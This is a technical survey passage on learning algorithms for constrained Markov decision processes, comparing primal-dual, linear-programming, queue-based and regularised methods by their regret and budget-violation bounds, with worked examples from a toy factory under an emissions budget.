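$$\tilde r = \bar r + b, \qquad \tilde c = \bar c - b, \qquad b \approx \sqrt{\frac{L}{n}} + H\sum_{s'}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\bar p(s')(1-\bar p(s'))L}{n}} + \frac{L}{n}\right).$$

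$L$ stands for logarithmic factors. The first term of the bonus covers errors in the measured reward and cost. The rest covers errors in the transition probabilities and includes the factor $H$ because these errors can distort the total reward or cost over all remaining steps.

Subtracting the bonus from the cost treats a little-tested furnace as cleaner than the data suggest. This risks exceeding the budget, but Efroni and colleagues do it to encourage exploration. If the furnace really is that clean, using it was right, and if it isn't, using it produces the measurements that shrink the bonus. A learner that always assumed the worst might reject the best policy forever after a few unlucky readings. With high probability, the optimistic estimates show the best policy within budget as meeting the budget in every episode, and they don't understate its profit.

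The bonuses are large at first. For the earlier toy factory with 10 states, 3 actions and 7 steps, $L$ is about 40 in the paper's formula for measured costs, given one budget, 10,000 episodes and a permitted failure probability of 5%. The first term alone stays above 1, the entire range of a single step's cost, until the learner has tried the same action in the same state on the same day of the week 40 times. The term falls to 0.1 after 4,000 such visits.

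### One episode of OptPrimalDual-CMDP

Written for rewards instead of the losses that Efroni and colleagues minimise, and for a single budget, an episode goes as follows.

1. The algorithm computes the bonuses from all the data so far.
2. It evaluates its current policy $\pi_t$ by working backwards from the last step. This gives $Q_r(s,a)$ and $Q_c(s,a)$, the estimated reward and cost from each state and action to the end of the episode. Large bonuses could push these estimates to absurd values such as negative emissions, so the algorithm cuts off cost estimates at zero and reward estimates at the number of steps left.
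3. It updates the policy by *mirror descent*, which multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with its priced value and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_t(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(\alpha\,[\,Q_r(s,a) - \lambda_t Q_c(s,a)\,]\big).$$

4. It updates the price by a projected gradient step, using the estimated cost $\hat V_c^{\pi_t}$ of the whole episode:

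$$\lambda_{t+1} = \min\big\{\rho,\; \max\{0,\; \lambda_t + \eta(\hat V_c^{\pi_t} - B)\}\big\}.$$

5. It runs $\pi_t$ for one episode and adds the new observations to its data.

In the two-mode factory from the previous section, the plain method jumped between dirty and clean production. Mirror descent moves gradually. Starting from equal probabilities, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a price of 0, one update raises the share of dirty production from 50% to 60%. At a price of 2, dirty production is worth $10 - 2\cdot 4 = 2$ and clean production is worth $6 - 2\cdot 1 = 4$, so an update from the same starting point would lower the share of dirty production to 45%.

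The price cap $\rho$ is the other difference from the plain method. It has to be low enough to keep the priced values bounded and high enough that overspending is never worthwhile. An unbounded price would make the policy updates erratic. Efroni and colleagues mention both requirements, and the proof uses both.

### The bounds

Let $N$ be the largest number of states that can follow any one state and action, and let $I$ be the number of budgets. With probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ enters only through logarithms,

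$$R(T) \le \tilde O\Big(H^2\sqrt{N|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|T} + (1+I\rho)H^2\sqrt{T}\Big),$$

$$W(T) \le \tilde O\Big(\big(1+\tfrac{1}{\rho}\big)H^2\sqrt{I N|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|T} + I H^2\sqrt{T}\Big),$$

apart from terms that do not grow with $T$. $R(T)$ is the reward regret and $W(T)$ the weak violation of the worst-hit budget, while $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The theorem as printed lacks the factor $|\mathcal A|$ under the roots, but the paper's own lemma on visit counts supplies it.

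Since $N$ is at most $|\mathcal S|$, the leading term is at most $H^2|\mathcal S|\sqrt{|\mathcal A|T}$. This is tighter than the version that Liu and colleagues attribute to this paper, which has $|\mathcal S|^3$ under the root. For the toy factory, the tighter bound reduces the constant from about 2,700 to about 850. The leading term then drops below the trivial limit of 7 units per episode after roughly 15,000 weekly episodes (close to three centuries) instead of 150,000.

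### From the price to the overspend

The violation bound is easiest to derive for a single budget. Write $g_t = V_c^{\pi_t} - B$ for the true overspend in episode $t$ and $\hat g_t$ for the estimate that goes into the price update. Leave the cap aside for the moment. With a starting price of zero, the inequality from the previous section then applies to the estimates:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat g_t \le \frac{\lambda_{T+1}}{\eta}.$$

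The earlier run of the two-mode factory with $\eta = 0.2$ used the true emissions. Suppose instead that dirty production is estimated to emit 3.4 units when it really emits 4, and that everything else is correct. With a budget of 2.5, the estimated overspend in each dirty episode is 0.9, so the price rises by only 0.18. The underestimate also makes dirty production look better than clean production up to a price of $4/2.4 \approx 1.67$. The factory therefore runs dirty for ten episodes, which brings the price to 1.8, and then switches. The estimated excess is 9, which equals $1.8/0.2$ as the inequality requires. The true excess is 15, which is 6 units higher because the estimate was 0.6 too low in each of the ten episodes.

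In general, then,

$$W(T) \le \frac{\lambda_{T+1}}{\eta} + E_T, \qquad E_T \ge \sum_{t=1}^{T} (g_t - \hat g_t),$$

where $E_T$ is an upper bound on the accumulated estimation error. If the factory never corrected its figure, 10,000 dirty episodes would add 6,000 units of error. If the error shrinks like $0.6/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ runs, they add only about 120, because $1 + 1/\sqrt{2} + \dots + 1/\sqrt{n}$ is at most $2\sqrt{n}$. The bonuses shrink at this rate. Spreading the visits over all states, actions and steps, and allowing for the effect of wrong transition probabilities on later steps, gives $E_T = \tilde O(H^2\sqrt{N|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|T})$. This is the leading term in both bounds.

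Bounding the other part, $\lambda_{T+1}/\eta$, requires an upper limit on the multiplier. As shown earlier, the Slater gap $\xi$ limits the optimal multiplier to $\lambda^\star \le H/\xi$ when the reward per step is at most 1. The multiplier the algorithm uses in a given episode can exceed this limit, so the algorithm caps it at $\rho = 2H/\xi$. With a step size of $\eta = \rho/(H\sqrt{T})$, $\lambda_{T+1}/\eta$ is then at most $\rho/\eta = H\sqrt{T}$.

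The two-mode factory's overspending grows with the square root of the number of episodes $T$ even when all its figures are known. Overspends and underspends are at most 1.5 per episode, so 1.5 replaces $H$ in the step size. The optimal price is $4/3$ and a suitable cap is $8/3$. For $T = 100$ the step size is about 0.18, and the factory has overspent by about 7.5 units by the time the price gets near $4/3$. For $T = 10{,}000$ the step is ten times smaller and the excess is about 75. For a million episodes the excess is about 750. A larger step would reduce the excess but would also raise the regret bound, which contains a term $\eta H^2T/2$. The choice $\eta = \rho/(H\sqrt{T})$ balances the two.

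### Splitting the combined bound

The inequality with $\lambda_{T+1}/\eta$ holds only as long as the price stays below the cap. When the cap binds, the update discards part of an overspend, and the price no longer records everything the factory has emitted. For this reason Efroni and colleagues compare the algorithm's prices with a fixed price $\lambda$ anywhere between 0 and $\rho$. Clipping the price to this range never moves it further from $\lambda$. Expanding the square $(\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda)^2$ and adding up over all episodes gives

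$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\lambda - \lambda_t)\,\hat g_t \;\le\; \frac{\lambda^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta H^2 T}{2}.$$

A similar inequality holds for the policy. Priced values lie within a range of $H(1+\rho)$, and standard results on mirror descent then limit how much the algorithm can lose against the best budgeted policy $\pi^\star$ at the prices it charged:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V_r^{\pi^\star} - \hat V_r^{\pi_t} + \lambda_t \hat g_t\big) \;\le\; M_T = (1+\rho)H^2\sqrt{2T\log|\mathcal A|}.$$

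This step uses the fact that $\pi^\star$ stays within budget, so a nonnegative price can only add to its priced value. Adding the two inequalities makes the terms with $\lambda_t$ cancel. Replacing estimates by true values costs at most $(1+\lambda)E_T$, which leaves a bound on the combined Lagrangian regret:

$$R(T) + \lambda W(T) \;\le\; M_T + \frac{\lambda^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta H^2T}{2} + (1+\lambda)E_T \qquad \text{for every } \lambda \in [0,\rho].$$

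Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the violation and gives the regret bound. With $\eta = \rho/(H\sqrt{T})$ it is $M_T + \rho H\sqrt{T}/2 + E_T$.

Setting $\lambda = \rho$ does not isolate the violation straight away, because regret can be negative. An overspending factory earns more than $\pi^\star$, and a large violation could hide behind a large extra profit. Strong duality limits how much extra profit an overspend can bring. No policy beats $\pi^\star$ by more than $\lambda^\star$ per unit of overspend, so $R(T) \ge -\lambda^\star W(T)$. Substituting this gives

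$$(\rho - \lambda^\star)\,W(T) \;\le\; M_T + \rho H\sqrt{T} + (1+\rho)E_T.$$

If the cap is at least twice the optimal price, then $\rho - \lambda^\star \ge \rho/2$, and dividing yields

$$W(T) \;\le\; 2\Big(1+\frac{1}{\rho}\Big)\Big(H^2\sqrt{2T\log|\mathcal A|} + E_T\Big) + 2H\sqrt{T}.$$

Without the factor of two in the cap, the violation can grow in proportion to $T$. Efroni and colleagues set $\rho$ to the profit that the best budgeted policy earns beyond a strictly safe one, divided by the safe policy's margin. In the two-mode factory this is $(8-6)/1.5 = 4/3$, which is also the optimal price. With that cap, the price climbs to $4/3$ and stops. Both modes are then worth the same, so mirror descent multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and the policy no longer changes. The share of dirty production is then above one half, because only an overspend can push the price up to the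 cap. A factory stuck at 90% dirty production overspends by 1.2 units in every episode. It also earns 1.6 more than $\pi^\star$, which equals the overspend multiplied by the price, so the combined regret does not grow even though the violation does. The result that Efroni and colleagues use for the split assumes a cap of at least twice the optimal price, and they remark that larger caps also work, so doubling $\rho$ fixes the problem.

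With $\rho = 2H/\xi$, a small Slater gap loosens the regret bound, which contains a term of order $H^3\sqrt{T}/\xi$, but hardly affects the violation bound, where $1+1/\rho$ is at most 1.5. The operator has to supply a lower bound on the gap and the number of episodes, because the cap and both step sizes depend on them.

### Solving the budgeted problem in every episode

The same paper contains two algorithms that do not use a dual variable, and their guarantees are stronger. Both solve a linear programme before each episode and run the resulting policy. OptCMDP optimises jointly over policies and the transition models compatible with the data. OptCMDP-bonus uses the observed transition frequencies and accounts for all the uncertainty through bonuses.

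The violation bound for these algorithms takes one line. The policy for episode $t$ meets the budget according to the estimates, so $\hat g_t \le 0$, and optimism ensures that $\hat g_t \le g_t$. Hence

$$[g_t]_+ \le g_t - \hat g_t .$$

The overspend in each episode is at most that episode's estimation error. Summing over episodes gives a bound of order $E_T$ on strong violation, which doesn't let underspending in one episode offset overspending in another. The primal-dual method has no such per-episode bound, because its policy need not meet the estimated budget in any given episode.

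A fourth algorithm, OptDual-CMDP, also adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, but in every episode it finds an optimal policy for the current multiplier, whereas OptPrimalDual-CMDP only slightly improves the previous policy. For a single budget, the four algorithms compare as follows.

| Algorithm | Computation per episode | Reward regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | linear programme, order $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^2\lvert\mathcal A\rvert H$ variables | $E_T$ | strong, $E_T$ |
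| OptCMDP-bonus | linear programme, order $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert\lvert\mathcal A\rvert H$ variables | $E_T$ plus a larger constant | strong, $E_T$ plus a larger constant |
| OptDual-CMDP | best policy at the current price | $E_T + \rho H\sqrt{T}$ | weak, order $E_T$ |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | evaluation of the current policy | $E_T + (1+\rho)H^2\sqrt{T}$ | weak, order $E_T$ |

With 1,000 states, 3 actions and 7 steps, the smaller linear programme has about 21,000 variables and the larger one about 21 million. The algorithm must solve whichever programme it uses again before every episode. For the toy factory with 10 states, the programmes have only 210 and 2,100 variables, so there is little reason to accept the weaker guarantee.

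Efroni and colleagues left open whether a Lagrangian method can have a bound on strong violation. They believed that the difference was not an artefact of their analysis and traced it to the known convergence guarantees for dual gradient methods. The two-mode factory supports this belief for OptDual-CMDP, because a method that always picks a best policy keeps switching between the modes, however small the price steps are, and its strong violation grows in proportion to $T$. OptPrimalDual-CMDP can hold a mixture of the two modes, but its proof does not rule out circling around the right mixture. Researchers later answered the question with algorithms that change the Lagrangian.

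### Overspending as a queue

At about the same time, Qiu, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss*, proved square-root bounds for a setting in which rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. For example, a factory's selling prices might change every week and become known only when the week is over. The costs vary at random around fixed averages, and the transition probabilities are fixed but unknown. Regret compares the learner with the best single policy within budget, chosen in hindsight. Qiu and colleagues allow arbitrary rewards but assume more feedback than Efroni and colleagues do. At the end of each episode, the learner sees the reward and cost of every action in every state, including those it did not try.

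Their algorithm keeps a backlog of overspending for each budget,

$$Q_{t+1} = \max\{0,\; Q_t + \text{estimated cost} - B\},$$

which behaves like a queue in front of a counter. Overspends join the queue, underspends serve it, and it can't become shorter than empty. When the algorithm plans the next episode, it weighs rewards by a constant $v$ and costs by $Q_t$. Only the ratio matters, so the backlog acts as a price of $Q_t/v$, and $1/v$ plays the part of the step size. With $v = 5$, the queue reproduces the earlier run of the two-mode factory with $\eta = 0.2$. The inequality between overspend and $\lambda/\eta$ becomes almost self-evident in this form, because the total estimated overspend can't exceed the length of the queue.

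Qiu and colleagues must still show that the queue stays short, and they do this without a cap. They use a *drift* argument, which shows that a long enough backlog must shrink on average. In the two-mode factory with $v = 5$, any backlog above 6.67 means a price above $4/3$, which makes the factory run clean and serve 1.5 units of the queue. The backlog can therefore never exceed 8.17. In an unknown environment with changing rewards, a long queue need not shrink in every episode, so they track it over stretches of $\sqrt{T}$ episodes. With $v = H\sqrt{T}$, they show that the backlog stays at order $H^2\sqrt{T}$ with high probability. They assume that the optimal prices for the average rewards over any such stretch are bounded, and show that this is a weaker requirement than a Slater gap.

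The queue combines the plan for one episode with the costs observed in the previous episode, so the violation bound includes the sum of the changes in the plan between consecutive episodes. The plan can change abruptly when the algorithm revises its set of plausible transition models. The algorithm revises this set only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, which is rare enough to preserve the $\sqrt{T}$ rate.

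Regret and weak violation are both of order $H|\mathcal S'|\sqrt{|\mathcal A|T}$, up to logarithms, where $\mathcal S'$ counts each state separately for each step. A factory with $|\mathcal S|$ states on each of $H$ days has $|\mathcal S'| = H|\mathcal S|$, so the bound becomes $H^2|\mathcal S|\sqrt{|\mathcal A|T}$. This matches the leading term in Efroni and colleagues' bound when any state can follow any other, so allowing arbitrary rewards does not change the rate. Each episode takes more computation than in OptPrimalDual-CMDP, because it requires optimising over policies and plausible transition models.

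### A lower bound for reward only

Qiu and colleagues compare their regret with a lower bound of order $\sqrt{H|\mathcal S'||\mathcal A|T}$, which Jaksch and colleagues proved for ordinary reinforcement learning in 2010. The lower bound also applies to budgeted problems, because an ordinary problem is a budgeted one whose budget is too large to constrain the learner. No algorithm can therefore guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ in every environment. Qiu and colleagues' upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{H|\mathcal S'|}$.

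The lower bound does not apply to violation. If the budget is so large that no policy can exceed it, violation is always zero. Even when some policies would exceed the budget, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues can keep violation at zero if it is given a strictly safe policy.

### Larger models

All these bounds grow with the number of states, which rules out applications with millions of states. *Linear mixture* models avoid this by assuming that the unknown transition probabilities at each step are a weighted sum of $d$ known functions, for example a blend of $d$ simulators. The learner then has to find only $d$ weights per step, however many states there are.

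For such models, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards*, prove bounds of order $\sqrt{d^2H^3T}$ on regret and weak violation when $d$ is large. They also explain why the split of the combined regret fails once rewards change between episodes. Strong duality compares each policy with the best budgeted policy for that episode's rewards, whereas regret compares the learner with one fixed policy for all episodes. A learner that adapts may collect more reward than every fixed policy without overspending, so $\lambda^\star$ per unit of overspend no longer limits how negative the regret can be.

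Their analysis uses a drift argument instead. In each episode, the algorithm reduces the price by a fraction $1/T$ before adding the new overspend, and it loosens the budget by about $H/\sqrt{T}$. This keeps the price at order $H^2/\xi$ without requiring $\xi$ as an input. The total overspend is again at most $\lambda/\eta$ plus estimation error, with additional terms of order $\sqrt{T}$ from the price reduction and the loosened budget.

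The full bounds also grow as the gap $\xi$ narrows, because they add $H^5\sqrt{T}/\xi^2$ to the regret and $H^3\sqrt{T}/\xi$ to the violation. The headline rate dominates only if $d$ is at least of order $H^{7/2}/\xi^2$, which is about 900 weights per step for 7 steps and a gap of 1 unit. With 10 weights, the gap term in the regret is about 90 times as large as the headline term, ignoring constants and logarithms. Yu and colleagues list this dependence on the gap as a limitation, and also that the violation bound allows cancellation. In 20 simulated runs of 2,000 episodes on one small problem, their algorithm had lower regret and violation than an earlier primal-dual method.

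Low-rank models also treat the $d$ functions as unknown, so the learner must discover useful features of the environment while it controls its resource use. Zhou and colleagues prove a $\sqrt{T}$ bound on regret and weak violation in this setting, but only for the policies that the algorithm returns after each round. To learn the features, the algorithm also has to take random actions, which it does with probability $t^{-p}$ in round $t$, where the designer picks the exponent $p$. The returned policies then have bounds of order $T^{1/2+p}$, and the random actions add a term of order $T^{1-p}$ for the policies that actually run. At $p = 0$ the returned policies reach $\sqrt{T}$, but the guarantee for actual resource use grows in proportion to $T$ and is worthless. Both exponents equal $3/4$ at $p = 1/4$.

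For a resource budget, $T^{3/4}$ is the relevant rate, because exploratory actions use up the budget just as other actions do. Over 10,000 rounds, it allows 1,000 units of violation where a square-root rate would allow 100, before constants. The algorithm starts each round by running a policy for a random number of steps to reach a typical state, and even the $T^{3/4}$ bound does not count these steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, they average about 100 per round.

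### Tasks without episodes

Some tasks, such as running a power station or a data centre, continue without resets. In these tasks, the budget limits long-run average consumption per step, and $T$ counts steps instead of episodes. Recent papers on this setting calculate regret and violation from actual rewards and costs, so they include chance overspending, although underspending at some steps still offsets overspending at others.

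The achievable rate depends on how freely the controller can move between states. Efficient algorithms reach $\sqrt{T}$ under strong assumptions, such as that every policy keeps returning to every state. A much weaker assumption is that the task is *weakly communicating*. This means that some policy can take the controller from any recurring state to any other, and that the controller eventually leaves all remaining states for good under every policy.

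Even strong duality was uncertain for these tasks. Suppose a machine can work at site A or site B, and moving between them takes a step. A fixed policy can keep it at one site forever, or split its time almost equally while travelling very rarely, but it cannot split its time equally without travelling. The set of achievable long-run visit frequencies is therefore missing some boundary points and is not convex, so the usual proof fails. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) shows that only boundary points other than corners can be missing. The interior points come arbitrarily close to the missing ones, and a linear objective always has an optimum at a corner, so the budgeted problem and its Lagrangian dual still have the same value.

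With duality restored, they split the combined regret much as in the episodic case and prove bounds of order $T^{2/3}$ on both regret and violation for *linear* models, in which the transition probabilities are linear in known features of the current state and action. Ghosh and colleagues proved the best earlier bound for an efficient algorithm in this setting, $T^{3/4}$, in 2023. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the new bound is 10,000 units and the earlier one about 32,000, while a square-root bound would be 1,000.

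The exponent $2/3$ comes from balancing two errors. The algorithm cuts the $T$ steps into blocks of length $H$, treats each block as an episode and updates the dual variable once per block. Each of the $T/H$ updates can be off by up to $H$, so the error from adjusting the dual variable is of order $H\sqrt{T/H} = \sqrt{HT}$, which grows with $H$. The planner also ignores what happens after each block ends. This adds a roughly constant error per block, or order $T/H$ in total, which grows as the blocks get shorter. The two errors are of the same order when $H = T^{1/3}$, and both are then of order $T^{2/3}$.

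Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, reach $\sqrt{T}$ for weakly communicating tasks with finitely many states by giving up the separate price update. They make the running overspend $z$ part of the state and change the reward for a step that moves it from $z$ to $z'$ to

$$r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z').$$

The function $\Phi$ is zero while the task is under budget ($z < 0$). Its slope then rises as $\Lambda z/w$ until $z$ reaches some point $w$, and stays at $\Lambda$ after that. The slope is in effect a unit penalty on further overspending. It is the queue again, with a step size of $\Lambda/w$ and a cap of $\Lambda$. The unit penalty now follows a fixed rule that the planner knows, so the planner can predict how overspending today will raise the penalty on overspending tomorrow. In a primal-dual method, the reward function changes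 with every update to the unit penalty, and the estimated values shift with it, which causes the slower rate.

The method is given the rewards, the costs and the Slater gap in advance and learns only the transition probabilities. Yu and colleagues call it efficient because its running time is polynomial, of order $|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|T^{5/2}$ operations. For the toy factory with 10 states and 3 actions, a million steps would take about $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations.

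## Counting every overspend: regularised primal-dual learning

Strong violation adds up the overspends without subtracting any underspends, so it stays small only if the overspends shrink toward zero. Efroni and colleagues left open whether a Lagrangian method can guarantee this. Later algorithms guarantee it either by adding terms to the Lagrangian that make the policy and the Lagrange multiplier converge, or by changing how the multiplier responds to the policy.

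### Why the plain method circles the optimum

In the two-mode factory, the best policy runs dirty production half the time, and the optimal carbon price is 4/3. Suppose the factory starts with an even mix and a price of zero. Dirty production is more profitable, so its share grows, emissions go over budget and the price rises. When the price reaches 4/3, the share stops growing, but it is now at its peak and the factory is far over budget, so the price keeps rising and the share starts to fall. When the share returns to one half, the price is at its peak, so the share falls much further. The same movement then happens in reverse, and the factory ends up where it started.

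A short calculation shows that this orbit does not shrink. Let $x$ be the share of dirty production, and suppose that mirror descent and the price update use the same small step $\eta$. The distance from the optimum is

$$\Phi = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi) + \tfrac12(\lambda-\lambda^\star)^2,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. One round of updates changes the first term by about $\eta(4-3\lambda)(x-\tfrac12)$ and the second by the same amount with the opposite sign. Apart from terms of order $\eta^2$, then, $\Phi$ stays constant. Those small terms push the policy outward until the floor and the cap on the price stop it.

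From the starting point described above, the share of dirty production swings between about 4% and 96%, and the price between 0 and 2.67. Each unit of overspend adds $\eta$ to the price, so each cycle takes $2.67/\eta$ units of overspend to raise the price from 0 to 2.67. A cycle lasts about $5.15/\eta$ episodes. The factory therefore overspends by an average of 0.52 units per episode, whatever the step size. With $\eta = 0.01$, strong violation reaches about 5,200 units after 10,000 episodes, while weak violation never goes much above 267.

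Müller and colleagues likewise attribute error cancellation to the oscillation itself, not to a weakness in the proofs. If the policies do oscillate, a sharper analysis of the plain method cannot give a useful bound on strong violation.

### Damping the orbit

Müller and colleagues build on a method that Ding and colleagues proposed in 2023 for a single budget and a known environment. It adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

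$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^\pi - \lambda(V_c^\pi - B) + \tau\Big(\mathcal H(\pi) + \tfrac12\lambda^2\Big), \qquad \mathcal H(\pi) = -\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H \log \pi_h(a_h \mid s_h)\Big].$$

The *entropy* $\mathcal H$ is zero for a deterministic policy and largest when all actions are equally likely. The policy maximises $L_\tau$, so this term rewards randomness. The price minimises $L_\tau$, so the quadratic term discourages high prices. The parameter $\tau$ sets the strength of both terms. At the optimal price, the plain Lagrangian does not favour the right mixture of modes for the two-mode factory. With the extra terms, the problem has a single optimal policy and price.

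The updates change only slightly:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_t(a \mid s)\exp\big(\eta\,[\,Q_r - \lambda_t Q_c + \tau Q_\psi\,](s,a)\big),$$

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \min\big\{\lambda_{\max},\; \max\{0,\; (1-\eta\tau)\lambda_t + \eta(V_c^{\pi_t}-B)\}\big\}.$$

$Q_\psi$ is the value of a bonus $\psi = -\log \pi_t(a \mid s)$ for rare actions. The bonus is weighted by $\tau$, so an action with probability 1% gets $4.6\tau$ and one with probability 99% gets only $0.01\tau$. In each episode, the dual variable shrinks by a fraction $\eta\tau$ before the new overspend is added.

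To prove that the updates converge, Müller and colleagues use the same distance $\Phi$ as in the factory calculation, but measure it from the optimum of the regularised problem. They weight the divergence in each state by how often the regularised optimal policy visits that state. In a known environment,

$$\Phi_{t+1} \le (1-\eta\tau)^t\,\Phi_1 + \tilde O\Big(\frac{\eta}{\tau}\,C\Big),$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the problem and the price cap. The first term says that the orbit now shrinks by a fraction $\eta\tau$ per episode. The second is a floor from the outward push of the $\eta^2$ terms, which damping can only balance.

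The unbounded bonus for rare actions complicates the proof. Ding and colleagues bound the bonus by keeping every probability above a minimum, which requires solving a small convex optimisation problem at every update. Müller and colleagues instead weight the squared bonus by the action's probability. The product $p(\log p)^2$ is at most 0.55 for any probability $p$, so the simple formula above suffices.

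Damping shifts the optimum slightly over budget. In a steady state, it lowers the price by $\eta\tau\lambda$ per episode, and only an overspend of $\tau\lambda$ can offset this. With $\tau = 0.1$, the two-mode factory settles at 54% dirty production and overspends by 0.13 units in every episode. That is much less than 0.52, but the total still grows in proportion to $T$. With $\tau = 0.01$, the permanent overspend is only 0.013, but the damping is ten times weaker, so at $\eta = 0.01$ the guaranteed time for $\Phi$ to shrink by a factor of $e$ rises from 1,000 to 10,000 episodes. Algorithms such as FlexDOME counter the remaining overspend by tightening the budget.

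### What a bound of $T^{0.93}$ promises

For several budgets at once, Müller and colleagues bound the overspend in episode $t$ on each budget by

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_t} \;+\; \tau\lambda_{\max} \;+\; \frac{H^2/\xi + \tau H\log|\mathcal A|}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

A high price cap reduces the last term and increases the middle one. In an unknown environment, the learner must also replace the true values with optimistic estimates, as in OptPrimalDual-CMDP. The learner estimates future entropy optimistically too, because the randomness of later actions depends on which states it reaches. Estimation errors add a term of order $\eta\lambda_{\max}\sqrt{T}$ to $\Phi$.

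Müller and colleagues balance all these terms by setting $\tau = T^{-1/7}$ and letting $\eta$ shrink as $T^{-5/7}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ grow as $T^{1/14}$. Each term in the bound on a late episode's overspend is then of order $T^{-1/14}$. Summing over $T$ episodes gives a bound of order $T^{13/14}$, or about $T^{0.93}$, on both strong violation and strong regret.

This settled the open question by showing that a primal-dual method with a modest running time can keep strong violation from growing in proportion to $T$. The guarantee is very weak for a particular budget. Constants aside, it allows a total overspend of about 380,000 units over a million episodes, while a square-root bound would allow 1,000. Halving the bound on overspend per episode takes about 16,000 ($2^{14}$) times as many episodes. In 2024 Kitamura and colleagues reached $T^{6/7}$ with a related algorithm, which lowers the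 total for a million episodes to about 139,000.

The recommended parameters are also impractical. For a million episodes of 5 steps, with one budget and a Slater gap of 1, they are $\tau \approx 0.14$ and $\eta \approx 0.000002$. The damping then takes about 3.5 million episodes to shrink $\Phi$ by a factor of $e$, which is more than the entire run.

### The simulation

Müller and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated CMDP with 5 states, 5 actions, 5 steps per episode and one constraint. They drew rewards and transitions at random, but made each action use as much of the budget as it earned in reward, apart from some noise. Oscillation requires a conflict between earning reward and staying within the budget. If reward and resource use are independent, a policy can usually earn well without using much of the resource, so the multiplier has little effect.

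They compared the regularised method with the plain primal-dual method of Efroni and colleagues, tried six parameter settings for each, and reported the best one, averaged over five runs. The plain method swung above and below the limit throughout the run, while the regularised method's swings faded and its policy settled. The plain method did better on weak regret and weak violation, so anyone using only those measures would have chosen the method that keeps breaking the constraint. The same contrast appeared for methods that compute a best policy for every value of the dual variable.

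A higher learning rate made the plain method oscillate faster, but only the regularisation parameter made the swings smaller. The factory calculation predicts this, since $\eta$ affects the length of a cycle but not its height.

The evidence comes from one small environment. Müller and colleagues infer, but don't prove, that the plain method's strong violation grows linearly, because its oscillations show no sign of fading. Over the episodes they plot, the running total is also consistent with sublinear growth. They tuned the parameters by hand because the benefit took too many episodes to appear with the theoretical values. The plots therefore support the damping mechanism but do not test the $T^{0.93}$ guarantee. In deep learning, practitioners damp the same oscillations with other techniques, mostly without guarantees.

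### A price with only two values

Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reach order $\sqrt{T}$ for strong regret and strong violation without any regularisation. After each episode, their algorithm CPD-PO estimates the expected cost of the policy it has just run, leaning towards a low estimate as optimistic methods do. If the estimate is within budget, the price for the next policy update is 0. If not, the price is

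$$M = \frac{H+1}{\xi}.$$

Each budget has its own Lagrange multiplier. CPD-PO passes the rewards, adjusted by these multipliers, to Luo and colleagues' 2021 policy-optimisation method. That method changes the action probabilities gradually, and its regret bound holds even if rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, so it can handle sudden changes in a multiplier.

The two-valued price reduces the oscillation, even though it jumps, because it depends only on the current policy and drops to zero as soon as the policy is back within budget. The plain price accumulates past overspends and stays high long after that. In the two-mode factory with known figures, a high price of 8/3 and a mirror descent step of 0.01, the share of dirty production starts at 50% and rises to 51%, then the high price pushes it back to 50%, and the cycle repeats. Strong violation after 10,000 episodes is about 150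 units, compared with 5,200 under the plain method. A smaller step narrows these swings, whereas in the plain method it only slows them down.

The proof rests on the same idea. Leaving estimation errors aside, the priced value of the current policy is always

$$F(\pi_t) = V_r^{\pi_t} - M\,\big[V_c^{\pi_t}-B\big]_+ .$$

No policy can gain more than $H/\xi$ in reward per unit of overspend, and $M$ is higher than that, so $F(\pi_t)$ never exceeds $V_r^{\pi^\star}$. The best budgeted policy $\pi^\star$ is within budget, so its own priced value is at least $V_r^{\pi^\star}$ in every episode. The regret bound for the policy updates therefore gives

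$$\sum_{t=1}^T \big(V_r^{\pi^\star} - F(\pi_t)\big) \le \tilde O(\sqrt T),$$

and because no term in this sum is negative, nothing can cancel. The bound carries over to strong regret, since $F(\pi_t)$ is at most $V_r^{\pi_t}$. It also carries over to strong violation, because $M$ exceeds $H/\xi$ by $1/\xi$, so every unit of overspend pushes $F(\pi_t)$ at least $1/\xi$ below $V_r^{\pi^\star}$.

For $I$ budgets, the result is

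$$S(T) \le \tilde O\Big(I H^3 |\mathcal S'|\sqrt{|\mathcal A|T} + I H^5\Big),$$

where $\mathcal S'$ counts each state separately for each step. The regret bound is the same divided by $\xi$. Stradi and colleagues thus match the growth rate of the linear-programming algorithms of Efroni and colleagues without solving a linear programme before every episode. The constants are worse, though. For the toy factory with 10 states, 3 actions and 7 steps, the leading constant is about 42,000, so the bound tells us nothing until roughly 35 million episodes have passed. The linear-programming bound becomes informative after about 15,000.

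CPD-PO also needs the Slater gap as an input, as do Müller and colleagues' parameter choices. Its guarantee bounds the total overspend across all episodes, but not the overspend of the final policy. A total of order $\sqrt{T}$ allows a large overspend in the last episode, and an operator who kept using that policy would continue to overspend.

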